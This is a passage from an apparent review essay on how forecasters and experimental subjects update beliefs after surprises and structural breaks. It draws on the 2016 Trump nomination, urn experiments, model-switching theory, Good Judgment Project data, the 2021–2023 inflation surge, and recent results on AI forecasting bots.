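Because the exponent is below 1, the curve exaggerates weak signals and understates strong ones. When the correct answer is 51 percent, the curve gives about 52, so subjects treat the card as twice as strong as it is. When the correct answer is 95 percent, it gives 88. In a 2023 draft of the paper by Augenblick and colleagues, the curve switches from exaggerating to understating at 64 percent. For a signal with d = 9, the curve implies that people multiply the odds by about 5. That is between the 3.5 of Wang and colleagues and the 5.6 implied by Massey and Wu's estimates, which is good agreement given that the experiments used different tasks and subjects.

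The proposed explanation is that people can easily tell which way a piece of news points but are unsure how much it matters, so they treat its importance as closer to average than it is. This fits the finding that the bias was larger among subjects who had less practice and among those who scored lower on a short test of careful reasoning.

Card counts on a computer screen are an unusual setting for studying judgment, so the same team also asked 500 basketball fans to predict the winner of a hypothetical professional game as it unfolded. A basket early in the game hardly changes a team's chances, but one near the end can decide the game. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter and underreacted in the fourth, switching in the third.

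The team then studied market prices, using more than 5 million transactions from a sports betting market, covering about 260,000 events, and roughly 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500 stock index. Nobody can say what the right price was on a given day, so they used the test that compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. They assumed that news is weak when the outcome is far off and strong when it is near. In both markets, prices moved too much early on. In the options market, from about two weeks before the contracts expired, prices moved by the right amount or too little.

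The market evidence is less direct than the experiments, because time left before an outcome is only a stand-in for the strength of the news, and option prices reflect traders' dislike of risk as well as their beliefs. But these traders had a lot of money at stake and plenty of practice, so it helps address the reasonable doubt that the laboratory results come from low stakes or inexperience. It also shows that prices that move by about the right amount overall, as Augenblick and Rabin found for Betfair's sports prices, could still move too much early and too little late.

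If the pattern held in the nomination race, bettors could have made too much of Rubio's third place in Iowa while most analysts made too little of Trump's months in the lead. In an extra treatment reported in the draft paper, subjects drew several cards and gave too little weight to the number of signals, which supports the complaint about the analysts. Discounting a long run of polls is partly excusable, however, because two national polls taken in the same week largely repeat each other, whereas separate draws of a card are independent.

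The theory also applies only when people notice a signal and know which way it points. A quiet week that Trump survived, for example, was easy to overlook. Augenblick and colleagues cite earlier work showing that investors underreact to the passage of time, which they attribute to inattention. When people can't tell which way the evidence points, the theory generally predicts too small a reaction, as with an analyst who was unsure whether a scandal would hurt Trump or rally his supporters.

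### Where the pattern breaks

The table for the urn task shows that simple rules of this kind can fail. In the stable setting, subjects overreact to the clear ball as well as to the noisy one, estimating 12 percent where 8 is correct. In the unstable setting, they underreact slightly to the noisy ball. Their mistake about q is large enough to outweigh or reverse the effect of their mistake about d.

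*Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) gives a general account of such cases, which its experiments support. It assumes that a signal's strength depends on several features of the situation, and that people start from what past experience has led them to expect, then adjust only partly for the features they notice. When people neglect one feature, they show the familiar pattern of overreacting to weak signals and underreacting to strong ones. When they neglect several, they may overreact to weak and strong signals alike, because ignoring one feature can make them too sensitive to another.

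A reader of polls could make this error by treating every pollster as equally reliable while paying close attention to the size of each lead. He would then make too much of any lead a bad pollster reports, whether small or large. So to predict which way a forecaster will go wrong, we need to know which features of the situation he is overlooking as well as how strong the evidence is.

How people respond to new information also depends on the question they are answering. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) gave subjects the same information for two tasks. Subjects underreacted when they judged which underlying state they were in, and overreacted when they revised a forecast of what would happen next. In 2015, "Does *The Party Decides* still hold?" was a question about the underlying state, and "Will Trump win?" was a forecast. An analyst could have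 been too slow to doubt the theory and too quick to change his odds on a candidate. The bettors who dropped Bush for Rubio while still expecting an establishment nominee looked somewhat like this.

Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, predict that people overreact when a situation is complex and the signals are noisy, because their attention is limited and they build a simplified picture of the situation. A nomination contest with about 16 candidates is complex, so on that reasoning forecasters should have overreacted to the summer polls, but most pundits underreacted. Perhaps the pundits already had a simplified picture, taken from the theory they trusted, in which early polls hardly mattered.

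### Rival explanations

Subjects in all the urn studies treat different settings too similarly, but psychologists disagree about why. In comments published alongside Wang and colleagues' eLife paper, one reviewer listed other causes that would produce much the same numbers.

- Some subjects may simply have ignored the probabilities on the screen, or handled them badly because most people struggle with probabilities in numerical form.
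- Subjects may have pulled each setting toward the average of all the settings in the experiment. The three values of q average about 0.05, and subjects did act as if the low one were higher and the high one lower.
- They may have reported probabilities closer to 50 percent than the ones they believed.
- They may have given too little weight to extreme probabilities, so that the 90:10 urn looked less lopsided than it was.

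The editors accepted that the design could not fully separate these possibilities, but thought the earlier work partly eased the concern. Massey and Wu's second experiment helps address this concern by using sequences of balls chosen so that the correct answer was the same in different settings. Sometimes the setting pointed strongly to a switch and the balls did not, and sometimes the reverse. A habit of shading answers toward 50 percent would affect both cases equally, yet subjects still gave too much weight to the balls. The pattern appeared again in a third experiment, where subjects only predicted the next ball and did not state a probability.

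Li and colleagues' students each saw only one setting, so the experiment gave them no average to be drawn toward, but they still showed system neglect. The neglect was somewhat milder than in the 2005 experiment, which suggests that a pull toward the average of that experiment's mixed settings accounted for part of the original effect.

Comparing the two studies that did mix settings leads to the same conclusion. Massey and Wu's values of q averaged about 0.09, against 0.05 in the replication. When the true value was 0.05, their subjects acted as if it were 0.058, and those in the replication as if it were 0.052. This difference is in the direction expected under the reviewer's explanation, but a strong pull toward the average should have made it several times larger. The two studies also used different groups of people in different countries.

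How to correct the error depends on its cause. If people overlook q because the latest news takes up their attention, having them write down how often the rules change before they look at the news may be enough. If they replace q with an average from their own experience, that exercise will only record the bias. An analyst who began following nominations in the 1980s had seen insiders unite behind the winner again and again, so his honest estimate of how often the system breaks down would have been close to never. To get a higher number, he would have needed to look back to 1972, or ahead to the warnings in Cohen and colleagues' article on the 2008 race.

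Even so, the subjects in these experiments had an easier job than he did. They knew that the rules might change, how likely a change was, and exactly what the new urn would contain.

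## What do people do when an event lies outside their model?

Bayes' rule gives no answer when something happens that a forecaster considered impossible. The rule divides by the probability of the evidence, so if that probability was zero, the forecaster is dividing zero by zero. A hypothesis that starts at zero also stays there, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. A forecaster who took "literally no chance" at face value in July 2015 could have kept Trump's odds at zero through one primary win after another, and would have had no rule for what to believe once Trump became the nominee.

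An event that nobody has thought of raises the same difficulty, because nobody has assigned it a probability. As Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020) recount in *Reverse Bayesianism*, the bank Lehman Brothers assumed in 2005 that the worst case for house prices was a 5 percent fall over three years, followed by a recovery. Lehman went bankrupt in 2008.

A tiny prior is almost as bad as a prior of zero. Suppose a forecaster gives a hypothesis one chance in a million, and each independent piece of evidence is five times as probable if the hypothesis is true. He needs nine such pieces to get past even odds, while someone who started at 10 percent needs two. A nomination contest may end before nine pieces of evidence appear.

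The obvious remedy, giving every possibility some probability beforehand, is hard to carry out. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein 2010) illustrates the difficulty with coin tosses. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair will still put the chance of heads at 50 percent after 100 heads in a row. If he allows for any degree of bias, 100 heads will convince him that the coin has two heads. But if the tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, then after 50 of each, Laplace's rule still gives a 51/102, or 50 percent, chance of heads on the next toss, although anyone watching would have seen the pattern. He could add alternation to the possibilities he considers, but other patterns would still be missing. A prior that covers every computable pattern exists in theory, but nobody can compute it. Weinstein compares demanding a complete prior to making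 a chess player choose his entire strategy before the first move.

### Switching models

In *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (2012), the economist Pietro Ortoleva proposed a rule for people who can't plan for everything. The person in his hypothesis-testing model proceeds as follows.

1. She gives a probability to each model of the world she can conceive of, and uses only the most probable one.
2. When news arrives, she checks how probable her model made it. If the probability is above a fixed threshold, she keeps the model and updates within it by Bayes' rule.
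3. If the probability is at or below the threshold, she goes back to the full list, updates the probability of every model by Bayes' rule, and adopts whichever is now the most probable.

Ortoleva's 2010 draft gives the example of an investor who chooses her portfolio with an economic model. After a financial crisis that was very unlikely under the model, she doubts the model itself rather than only adjusting her forecasts within it.

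Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster of the nomination race has two models. He gives a 90 percent probability to the first, in which *The Party Decides* holds, and 10 percent to the second, in which it has failed. An outsider who leads the polls has a 50 percent chance of still leading a month later if the theory holds, and a 90 percent chance if it has failed. Trump's chance of the nomination is 5 percent under the first model and 60 percent under the second, and for simplicity these chances stay fixed over time. The threshold for switching models is 5 percent. The table compares this switcher with an ordinary Bayesian who uses both models throughout, as in the earlier two-hypothesis calculation.

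| Months in the lead | Chance of such a lead if the theory holds | Bayesian's trust in the theory | Bayesian's forecast for Trump | Switcher's forecast for Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 90% | 10.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 50% | 83% | 14% | 5% |
| 2 | 25% | 74% | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 61% | 27% | 5% |
| 4 | 6% | 46% | 35% | 5% |
| 5 | 3% | 32% | 42% | 60% |

The switcher's forecast stays at 5 percent for four months and then jumps to 60. In the fourth month he still relies entirely on the theory, although the Bayesian already thinks it is more likely to be false than true. A month later he overshoots by dropping the theory when he should still give it a 32 percent chance of being true. The news that sets off the jump is no more surprising than the news in earlier months, but it brings the running total below the threshold.

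For the same reason, the outcome depends on how he divides the evidence. If he tested each month's news separately, he would never doubt the theory, since no single month's news has a probability below 50 percent. A higher threshold also doesn't always make him switch earlier. With a threshold of 20 percent, he would reopen the question after three months, find the theory still ahead at 61 percent, and keep it.

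Analysts changed their opinion of Trump within a few weeks around the start of 2016, which looks a little like the last two rows of the switcher's column. This is weak evidence for the model, because the start of voting also brought strong new evidence that any forecaster should have responded to.

Ortoleva's draft offers some reasons why people use one model when several are available, even though this seems irrational. Working out the predictions of every model takes effort, and people may dislike being reminded that they don't know which one is right. They also tend to ignore small probabilities and may prefer simple explanations. Using one model may even improve their forecasts, because someone who considers many complicated theories can fit one to chance patterns in past data.

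This theory of model switching has two weaknesses. It covers an event that a person's current model ruled out only if another model on her list allowed it, so it doesn't cover events she never imagined. It is also easy to fit after the fact. Weinstein points out that a theorist who can freely choose the probabilities of the models can reproduce almost any pattern of belief change. The theorist can also set the threshold anywhere below 100 percent. The switcher in the table makes definite predictions only because the example fixed his models, his trust in them and his threshold in advance.

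### What a jump costs

Decision theorists object to sudden jumps because a bookmaker can profit from them. Suppose that in July the switcher from the table sells a bookmaker a ticket that pays $100 if Trump wins the nomination. The price is $5, which is fair under the switcher's model, and the sale is void if Trump's lead doesn't last five months. By December the lead has lasted, and the switcher now thinks the ticket is worth $60. He buys it back at that price, so he has lost $55 whether or not Trump is nominated.

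The bookmaker can also make him lose if the lead collapses. The switcher's model gives a five-month lead 1 chance in 32, so in July he will accept a bet that pays him $53.28 if the lead lasts and costs him $1.72 if it doesn't. With that bet added, he loses $1.72 in every case.

A set of bets like this, in which a person accepts each one but is certain to lose overall, is a Dutch book. Under Weinstein's assumptions, only people who always follow Bayes' rule are safe from Dutch books. But he also proved that the certain loss is at most the probability, under the person's initial model, of ever switching, multiplied by the most the person can win or lose on bets made after switching. Here the limit is 1/32 of $60, or about $1.88. In Weinstein's example, someone who expects to switch 5 percent of the time and never risks more than $100 afterward faces a certain loss of at most $5.

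The loss stays small only if switches are rare, and a 5 percent threshold doesn't guarantee that. A forecaster who considers 25 outcomes equally likely gives each 4 percent, so he will reject his model whichever one occurs. Weinstein proposes that the forecaster name, well in advance, the events that would make him switch, and choose events whose combined probability is low under his current model. In the example, he could announce in July that a five-month lead would end his trust in the theory.

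A Dutch book measures only inconsistency, which in this example is a smaller problem than bad forecasting. In the fourth month the switcher would still sell for $5 a ticket that the Bayesian values at $35. Weinstein deliberately leaves such losses out of his measure, because a person can be perfectly consistent and still badly wrong. He wanted to show that people can tolerate some inconsistency if it lets them correct a bad model.

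### When a new possibility appears

Sometimes the surprise is a new item on the list of possible outcomes. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that people should then take probability from all the old outcomes in the same proportion, so that the old outcomes keep their relative odds. They named this reverse Bayesianism. Ordinary updating removes possibilities and keeps the ratios among those that remain, and their rule does the same when possibilities are added. In symbols, for any two old outcomes i and j,

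old probability of i / old probability of j = new probability of i / new probability of j.

Suppose that in May 2015 a forecaster gave Bush a 40 percent chance of the nomination and Rubio and Walker 30 percent each, without thinking of Trump. He then decides that Trump deserves 10 percent. Under reverse Bayesianism, Bush's chance falls to 36 percent and the other two fall to 27 percent each. The rule doesn't determine whether 10 percent is right for Trump.

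The rule is clearly right when someone adds an unknown number of red marbles to an urn with 50 black and 50 white ones, because black and white must remain equally likely. It is less clearly right for the nomination. If Trump's lead was evidence that endorsements no longer mattered much, then Bush, who depended on them, should have lost ground to Cruz as well as to Trump.

Becker and colleagues tested the rule on 344 people in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe. The subjects watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 balls worth 190, without being told these numbers. They estimated the probability of each prize, with payments that rewarded honest answers. Then the experimenters brought out a second, hidden urn, showed that it held a new prize worth either 15 or 375 tokens, and poured its 15 balls into the first. The subjects estimated the probabilities again.

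The new urn would have been a complete surprise if it had come without warning and affected the payment for answers subjects had already given. Becker and colleagues thought that doing both might deceive people, so they gave each group only one of these features. One group had no warning, but the new urn did not affect the payment for their earlier answers. The other group heard beforehand that new kinds of balls might appear, and the new urn did affect the payment for their earlier answers.

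Subjects lowered their estimates for the 80-token prize by 8 to 10 percentage points and for the 190-token prize by 11 to 14. The true changes were 8 and 12 points, though subjects didn't know how many balls had been added. The ratio between the two estimates stayed about the same on average. For each of the four combinations of warning and prize, the data were 7 to 16 times as probable if the average ratio had not changed as under the alternative that Becker and colleagues specified. A different statistical test found a tiny shift in the group that was warned and saw the large prize.

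The result holds better for averages than for individuals. Only about one subject in five kept exactly the same ratio, while the rest shifted it slightly up or down. People who follow the rule roughly and answer with some error would produce this pattern.

Before the surprise, 327 of the 344 subjects gave estimates that added up to 100 percent, which left no room for a prize they hadn't seen. Only six of the 193 subjects who knew that new prizes might come left room for one. But the experimenters had not asked about unseen prizes, and most people probably make their percentages add up to 100 by habit.

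A second experiment tested this directly with 174 people at the University of Warwick. The plan was for 300, but the COVID-19 pandemic stopped the sessions. Each subject drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns, each holding 100 marbles in two to four colors. After every draw, they estimated how many marbles in the urn had each color they had seen, and how many had colors they hadn't. With a correction for multiple tests, none of the nine comparisons showed a significant change in the estimated ratios between known colors when a new one appeared.

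Some of that stability was inertia. In about two thirds of the cases where a ratio stayed exactly the same, the subject had left all the old estimates unchanged, which could be done with a button that filled in the previous answers. Leaving them unchanged could also be sensible for someone who had already set aside enough for unseen colors and now gave that share to the new one.

About a third of the subjects still expected another color after 30 draws. But the more new colors subjects had seen, the fewer they expected, and those whose first urn held four colors were no quicker to expect surprises in later urns than those whose first urn held two. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since the urns were unrelated. In 2023 slides also titled *Reverse Bayesianism*, Becker and colleagues report that people's separate estimates for a new color and for any colors still unseen added up to more than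 their earlier estimate for all unseen colors together. A forecaster who lumps unlikely candidates together as "someone else" may likewise underestimate their chances.

In both experiments the old balls or marbles were still in the urn after the surprise. The journal version of this research, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), also examines situations in which the whole regime might change. There, people eventually gave up their old model and adopted a completely different view of the odds. This finding fits both the switcher and a Bayesian who began nearly certain of the old model, since either would change their mind late. Reverse Bayesianism alone would not have predicted it, because that rule preserves the old relative odds.

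### Picking one model or averaging several

Aina and Schneider (2025), in *Weighting Competing Models*, tested more directly whether people use one model or several. Subjects saw a signal and had to judge which of two equally likely states was true. They were shown two models of how the signal might have arisen and knew that the computer had picked one at random. Each subject did seven tasks and saw some pairs of models twice. The experimenters also told them what each model implied about the state, so they only had to decide how much weight to give each model.

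Only 8 percent of the answers matched Bayes' rule, which weights each model by its probability after the signal. The most common approach, used in a third of the answers, was to rely entirely on the model that best fitted the signal. In another 18 percent, subjects weighted the models by their starting probabilities, as if the signal contained no information about which model was right. In 12 percent, they relied on the worst-fitting model, which Aina and Schneider mostly attribute to mistakes in judging the fit. More than 40 percent of the subjects used the same approach in all seven tasks.

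The table applies each approach to the earlier two-hypothesis example for January 2016, in which the forecaster began with 90 percent trust in the theory.

| Approach | Share of answers in the experiment | Forecast for Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the best-fitting model | About 33% | 60% |
| Weight the models by their starting probabilities | 18% | 10.5% |
| Use only the worst-fitting model | 12% | 5% |
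| Bayes' rule | 8% | 25% |

Choosing the best-fitting model gives 60 percent because it ignores how much the forecaster trusted the theory to begin with. A person following Ortoleva's rule would take that trust into account and still say 5 percent, since the theory remained the more probable model at 64 percent. The experiment therefore supports his assumption that people tend to use one model at a time, but it doesn't test his threshold.

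Silver's 12 or 13 percent that month is close to the forecast of someone who kept updating Trump's chances but never let the polls change their trust in the theory. It is also close to the previous section's 14 percent for system neglect, so we can't tell from Silver's number alone which mistake he made, if he made either.

Subjects in the experiment saw both models, which forecasters often do not. In a follow-up study, Aina and Schneider made some subjects click to reveal each model's prediction, and gave others no starting probabilities for the models. Subjects revealed both predictions in 84 percent of the tasks. Under every condition, 44 percent of answers relied on the best-fitting model alone, so people who had looked at both models often used only one.

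Relying on whichever model fits best can make someone more confident no matter what happens. In a made-up example, an investor considers two models of a stock equally probable. Under the momentum model, there is a 75 percent chance that the price rose last month, and the chance that it will rise next month is 60 percent after a rise and 20 percent after a fall. Under the reversal model, there is a 25 percent chance that the price rose last month, and the chance that it will rise next month is 20 percent after a rise and 60 percent after a fall.

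The investor adopts whichever model better fits last month's price change, which is momentum after a rise and reversal after a fall. Either way, he expects the price to rise next with probability 60 percent. A Bayesian who weights both models puts the probability at 50 percent in both cases, because last month's price contains no information about the next one.

In half of the cases where Aina and Schneider could check a subject's answers to both possible signals, the subject's confidence in one state rose whichever signal came. This breaks the averaging rule from the earlier Iowa calculation. A pundit in 2015 could have made the same error by reading every rise in Trump's polls as a bubble and every fall as the bubble bursting.

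## Which forecasters and methods recover fastest after a structural break?

Most subjects in the urn and card experiments were doing an unfamiliar task. Research on people who forecast well comes mainly from the Good Judgment Project.

The Good Judgment Project won a forecasting competition that ran from 2011 to 2015, in which five teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of questions about world politics, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The project gave a randomly chosen half of its volunteers an hour of training, and each year it put the new superforecasters into teams. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that the project beat the control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second, which apparently means its Brier scores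 were lower by those amounts. About 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status the next year, so luck can't explain most of their success.

The tournament's organizers chose questions that could reasonably be given a probability between 10 and 90 percent. In July 2015 most analysts put Trump's chance of nomination far below 10 percent, so a question about it would not have qualified. The tournament is therefore good evidence about forecasting in general but weaker evidence about forecasting events that a trusted theory almost rules out.

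### Small steps and large ones

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied how 515 of the project's forecasters, who worked alone, revised their answers on 481 questions. They measured each person's habits on half of their questions and accuracy on the other half, so that a lucky run could not inflate both. The average forecaster revised once per question, by 20 percentage points. Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and moved by 11 points at a time.

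Forecasters who revised often and in small steps had an average Brier score of 0.29, compared with 0.43 for those who revised rarely and in large steps. The tournament used the doubled version of the score, on which answering 50 percent to every yes-or-no question gives a score of 0.5. People who often re-entered the same number also did slightly worse.

Forecasters who made small revisions were already more accurate in their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that other forecasters should shrink their revisions. People who revised often started no better than anyone else and improved as they went. Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each revision had been smaller or larger. Shrinking the revisions made scores up to 4 percent worse, while enlarging them by 20 to 30 percent improved scores by only 0.3 percent,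 so the forecasters were, if anything, revising slightly too little.

Yet by Augenblick and Rabin's test, the project's forecasters moved their predictions too much on average. They could still have typically underreacted to news, because random errors in their revisions add movement. Those who made small revisions came closest to the right amount of movement.

Atanasov and colleagues found that forecasters who revised often and in small steps scored better. They concede that regime shifts might have produced different results, but they think this unlikely because the tournament covered upheavals such as the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis. They add that their results would hold even if more of the questions had ended in change. Their appendix supports this only in part. Among questions with a clear status quo, 77 percent ended with it intact. On questions that had a deadline and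 ended with the status quo intact, forecasters whose revisions were one standard deviation larger had clearly worse scores, by 0.087 on a standardized scale. On all other questions the gap was 0.028, too small to distinguish from zero. The advantage of revising often was only slightly smaller on those other questions, at 0.045 compared with 0.053.

The comparison is rough, because the second group of questions mixes real changes with elections that had no deadline, and only 165 people answered enough of them. But it suggests that frequent revision is the habit that still helps when something changes. Small steps may partly reflect starting near the right answer on questions where little happened.

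Frequent small revisions can also add up to a large change. Four revisions of 11 points in the same direction total 44 points, more than twice the average forecaster's single revision. The forecaster in the worked example needed to move only about 3 points a month to go from 5 percent in July to 25 percent in January. Trump's rise was slow enough for someone with this habit to keep up without making a dramatic revision. Beugoms had a further advantage because his first forecast was already high.

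When a structural break happens in a day, forecasters have no time to update gradually. According to Kokotajlo, Tetlock advises making many small updates and an occasional big one when the situation calls for it. That is sensible, but the hard part is recognizing when a big update is needed.

### Why forecasting formulas fail after a break

Economists have studied this problem in detail, because they use formulas whose mistakes they can take apart. In 1996 the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry showed that when a break ruins a forecast, the usual cause is a shift in the terms that set a series' average level, as Stevanović (2026) recounts in *Who Saw It Coming?*

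A simple formula shows why. Let μ be the long-run average of a series and ρ the share of any gap from that average that lasts until the next period. The forecast is

next value = μ + ρ × (last value − μ).

Suppose a formula forecasts the next value as μ + ρ(last value − μ), where μ is the series' average. With μ = 10 and ρ = 0.5, a value of 12 leads to a forecast of 11. If the true average rises to μ′, the forecasts will be too low by (1 − ρ)(μ′ − μ) on average in every period. For example, if the average doubles to 20, they will be 5 too low on average. If ρ changes to ρ′ instead, each miss is (ρ′ − ρ)(last value − μ) on average, and these misses cancel out over time because the series is above its average about as often as below. Analysts who kept expecting Trump's support to fall back to the level of earlier outsiders made the first kind of mistake.

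Here is a small invented series in which the average moves from 10 to 20 after the fifth value:

10, 12, 10, 8, 10, 16, 18, 20, 19, 20.

The formula predicts 10 for the sixth value and misses by 6. It predicts 13, 14, 15 and 14.5 for the last four values, and the last prediction is still more than 5 too low. Forecasters have several ways to reduce such errors.

In what economists call an **intercept correction**, the forecaster adds the formula's last error to its next forecast. The formula was 6 too low on the sixth value, so the forecaster raises the next forecast from 13 to 19, and the actual value is 18. This works because errors tend to repeat after a shift in the average. When the average hasn't shifted, the last error is only noise, and adding it makes the next forecast noisier. If the errors are independent and have the same variance, the correction doubles the variance of the forecast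 error.

**Forecasting changes instead of levels** avoids pulling the forecast back toward an old average, so a single shift in the level does little lasting damage. The series had no trend before the break, so the best guess for the next change is zero and the forecast is the last value. But this method also treats every temporary movement as permanent.

The forecaster can **shorten the data window**, keeping the formula but recalculating μ from only the last four values. The idea goes back to Pesaran and Timmermann (2007), who, according to Stevanović, found that using only data from the current regime can improve accuracy after a break. Right after a break there are hardly any such data, so a short window either includes old values or relies on very few new ones.

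**Averaging several models** means, in this case, taking the midpoint between the original formula's forecast and the last observed value. This is always more accurate than the worse of the two forecasts, but seldom as accurate as the better one.

The table shows each method's average absolute error on values two to five, before the break, and on values seven to ten, after it. It leaves out the sixth value, which every method missed by 5 or 6.

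| Method | Before the break | After the break |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Average from the last four values | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Midpoint of formula and last value | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Last value | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Formula plus last error | 2.3 | 1.4 |

The methods that recover fastest do worst when nothing has changed. Adding the last error to the forecast makes it worse by about 0.75 per period in stable times and better by 3.75 per period after the break. It therefore helps overall only if more than one period in six comes after a shift that the formula has missed. As in the urn experiments, the best method depends on how often the rules change.

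### The inflation surge of 2021 to 2023

US inflation was mostly low and stable for more than three decades from the mid-1980s. Stevanović calculates that consumer prices rose at an average annual rate of 6.9 percent in 2021. The table shows what forecasters expected for that year and the month of each forecast.

| Forecasters | Early 2021 | Spring | Late summer | End of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
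| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 2.5 (Feb) | 3.4 (May) | 5.1 (Aug) | 4.6 (Nov) |
| Federal Reserve policymakers | 2.4 (Mar) | 3.4 (Jun) | 4.2 (Sep) | 5.3 (Dec) |
| Blue Chip survey of economists | 2.4 (Mar) | 3.3 (Jun) | 4.2 (Sep) | 4.6 (Dec) |

These groups forecast different measures of inflation, so none of their numbers is exactly comparable with 6.9. The average price level in 2021 was about 4.7 percent higher than in 2020, and if the Blue Chip economists meant that measure, their December figure was nearly right. The revisions are more informative than the level of the forecasts. The Blue Chip consensus changed eleven times between January and December, always upward and never by more than 0.6 points. If upward and downward revisions were equally likely, all eleven would go in the same direction about once in a thousand times.

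That looks like underreaction, though people chose to study 2021 because inflation surged, and averages of many forecasters move more smoothly than individual forecasts. It also shows the limits of the frequent, small revisions that Atanasov and colleagues praised, since these economists revised that way and were still months late.

Stevanović tested how well formulas would have forecast 2021 inflation using data up to December 2020. His benchmark, a close relative of the invented formula above, was fitted to monthly inflation since 1960. Its estimates imply a long-run average of 3.5 percent, which was also its forecast for 2021. More adaptive methods did no better. A model that can switch between low-inflation and high-inflation regimes forecast 3.3 percent, because by the end of 2020 it assigned almost no probability to the high one. A model whose parameters drift with the data forecast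 1.7 percent, because it had adjusted to the low inflation of the pandemic's first year. Five machine-learning models, which used about 128 economic series, forecast 3.0 percent on average. Averaging them didn't help because all five were trained on the same mostly calm decades.

The methods that came close used data from the 1970s. Fitting the benchmark only to data from 1973–1980 raised its long-run average to about 8 percent and its forecast for 2021 to 6.2 percent. Adding the errors that the benchmark would have made in 1978 gave 6.8 percent, almost exactly right for the year. That match is partly luck, since the same forecast was 7 points too low for October and 3 points too high for July. A more cautious version, which averaged the errors from the whole period, gave 5.0 percent.

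Unlike the remedies in the invented example, this one does not wait for the break to show up in the data. The forecaster has to decide beforehand which past period the future will resemble. Stevanović points to signs visible in December 2020, including strained supply chains, rising oil prices and very loose monetary policy. He also says he made a forecast of this kind in May 2021, so the idea didn't come purely from hindsight. In his sensitivity test, 34 of 56 choices of window gave forecasts between 5.5 and 8.5 percent. But the surges he tests are those of 2021 and 1979, and success in those years can't show how often the method would raise a false alarm.

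Ordinary Americans show a similar difference. In February 2021, before the large price increases, people over 60 expected 4 percent inflation over the coming year, while people under 40 expected 3 percent. By the middle of the year the gap had grown to nearly 2 points. Stevanović attributes the gap to memories of the 1970s. Older people had already expected about half a point more inflation before 2020, when prices were stable, so some of their success in 2021 came from a standing bias. The widening gap is better evidence that experience helped them recognize the change.

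Britain had a worse surge, with inflation reaching 11.1 percent, according to the Economics Observatory. The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, former Federal Reserve chairman, to review its forecasting. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that the typical error (root mean squared error) in its year-ahead inflation forecasts rose from 0.64 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 4.60 from spring 2021 to autumn 2023. Outside forecasters' typical error rose from 0.62 to 4.67, and their errors had a correlation of 0.97 with the Bank's. Among five other central banks, the typical error during the surge ranged from 3.07 in Canada to 5.01 in Sweden.

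Bernanke concluded that unusually large errors were probably inevitable, given the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the jump in energy prices. But he criticized the Bank for "excessive incrementalism," because its staff began each quarterly forecast from the previous one and made marginal adjustments. He said gradual adjustment is usually sensible but can keep forecasters from noticing that the structure of the economy has changed. He recommended that staff identify the sources of large errors and meet regularly with policymakers to consider changing key assumptions outright.

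This is the best argument in these reviews against relying on small steps. But outside forecasters, who did not follow the Bank's procedure, missed by about as much, so the procedure probably wasn't the main cause of the errors. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate relative to common benchmarks. But Hendry and Muellbauer (2024), in *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting*, called Bernanke's language diplomatic and said his report exposed "deep-seated failings." The Bank examined its past errors in a *Forecast Evaluation Report* (January 2026), in line with Bernanke's recommendation.

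### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people on ordinary questions. The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots built on language models answer the same questions as a team of ten professional forecasters. The ten best bots, scored as a team, trailed the professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 (over 99 questions), and by 0.26 that summer (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot that summer, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the top ten, trailing by 12 points.

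The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, using different questions. The superforecasters in that comparison last gave forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done since. On some questions it also shows forecasters the current market price. *The copier line* reports that none of the 527 forecasters on the site demonstrably beat that price, and 442 did worse. A bot can look skilled on such questions mainly by staying close to the market price, which would not have helped in October 2015, when bettors favored Rubio.

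None of this directly tests recovery from a break. The regular bot tournaments do not require entrants to update their forecasts, according to Metaculus (2026). Metaculus also tells its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because "the world changes slowly most of the time." This is good advice for most questions, but not for the rare one in which the theory has failed. These bots finished outside the top ten in the spring, and the winners use their own methods, so the instruction is weak evidence of how the best systems behave.

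Studies of how models respond to new information have found mixed results. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) found that adding news reports improved forecasts on some subjects and worsened them on others, partly because models overreacted to weak signals, giving too much weight to rumors and recent events. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) showed models a chart of 40 simulated values, asked for the next two, and repeated the exercise as new values arrived. The larger models forecast more rationally, while the smaller ones made errors like those of human subjects. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) found that models that read the day's company news could not tell which stock-price moves would last and which would reverse, though competition among traders makes this a very hard test.

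The models also learned from what people wrote before the break, so their errors may not be independent of human ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between the error patterns of language models' forecasts and those of human forecasts from before ChatGPT. If that holds for major surprises, someone who checks a popular theory with a language model may get the same theory back, as people who checked the betting markets did in 2015.

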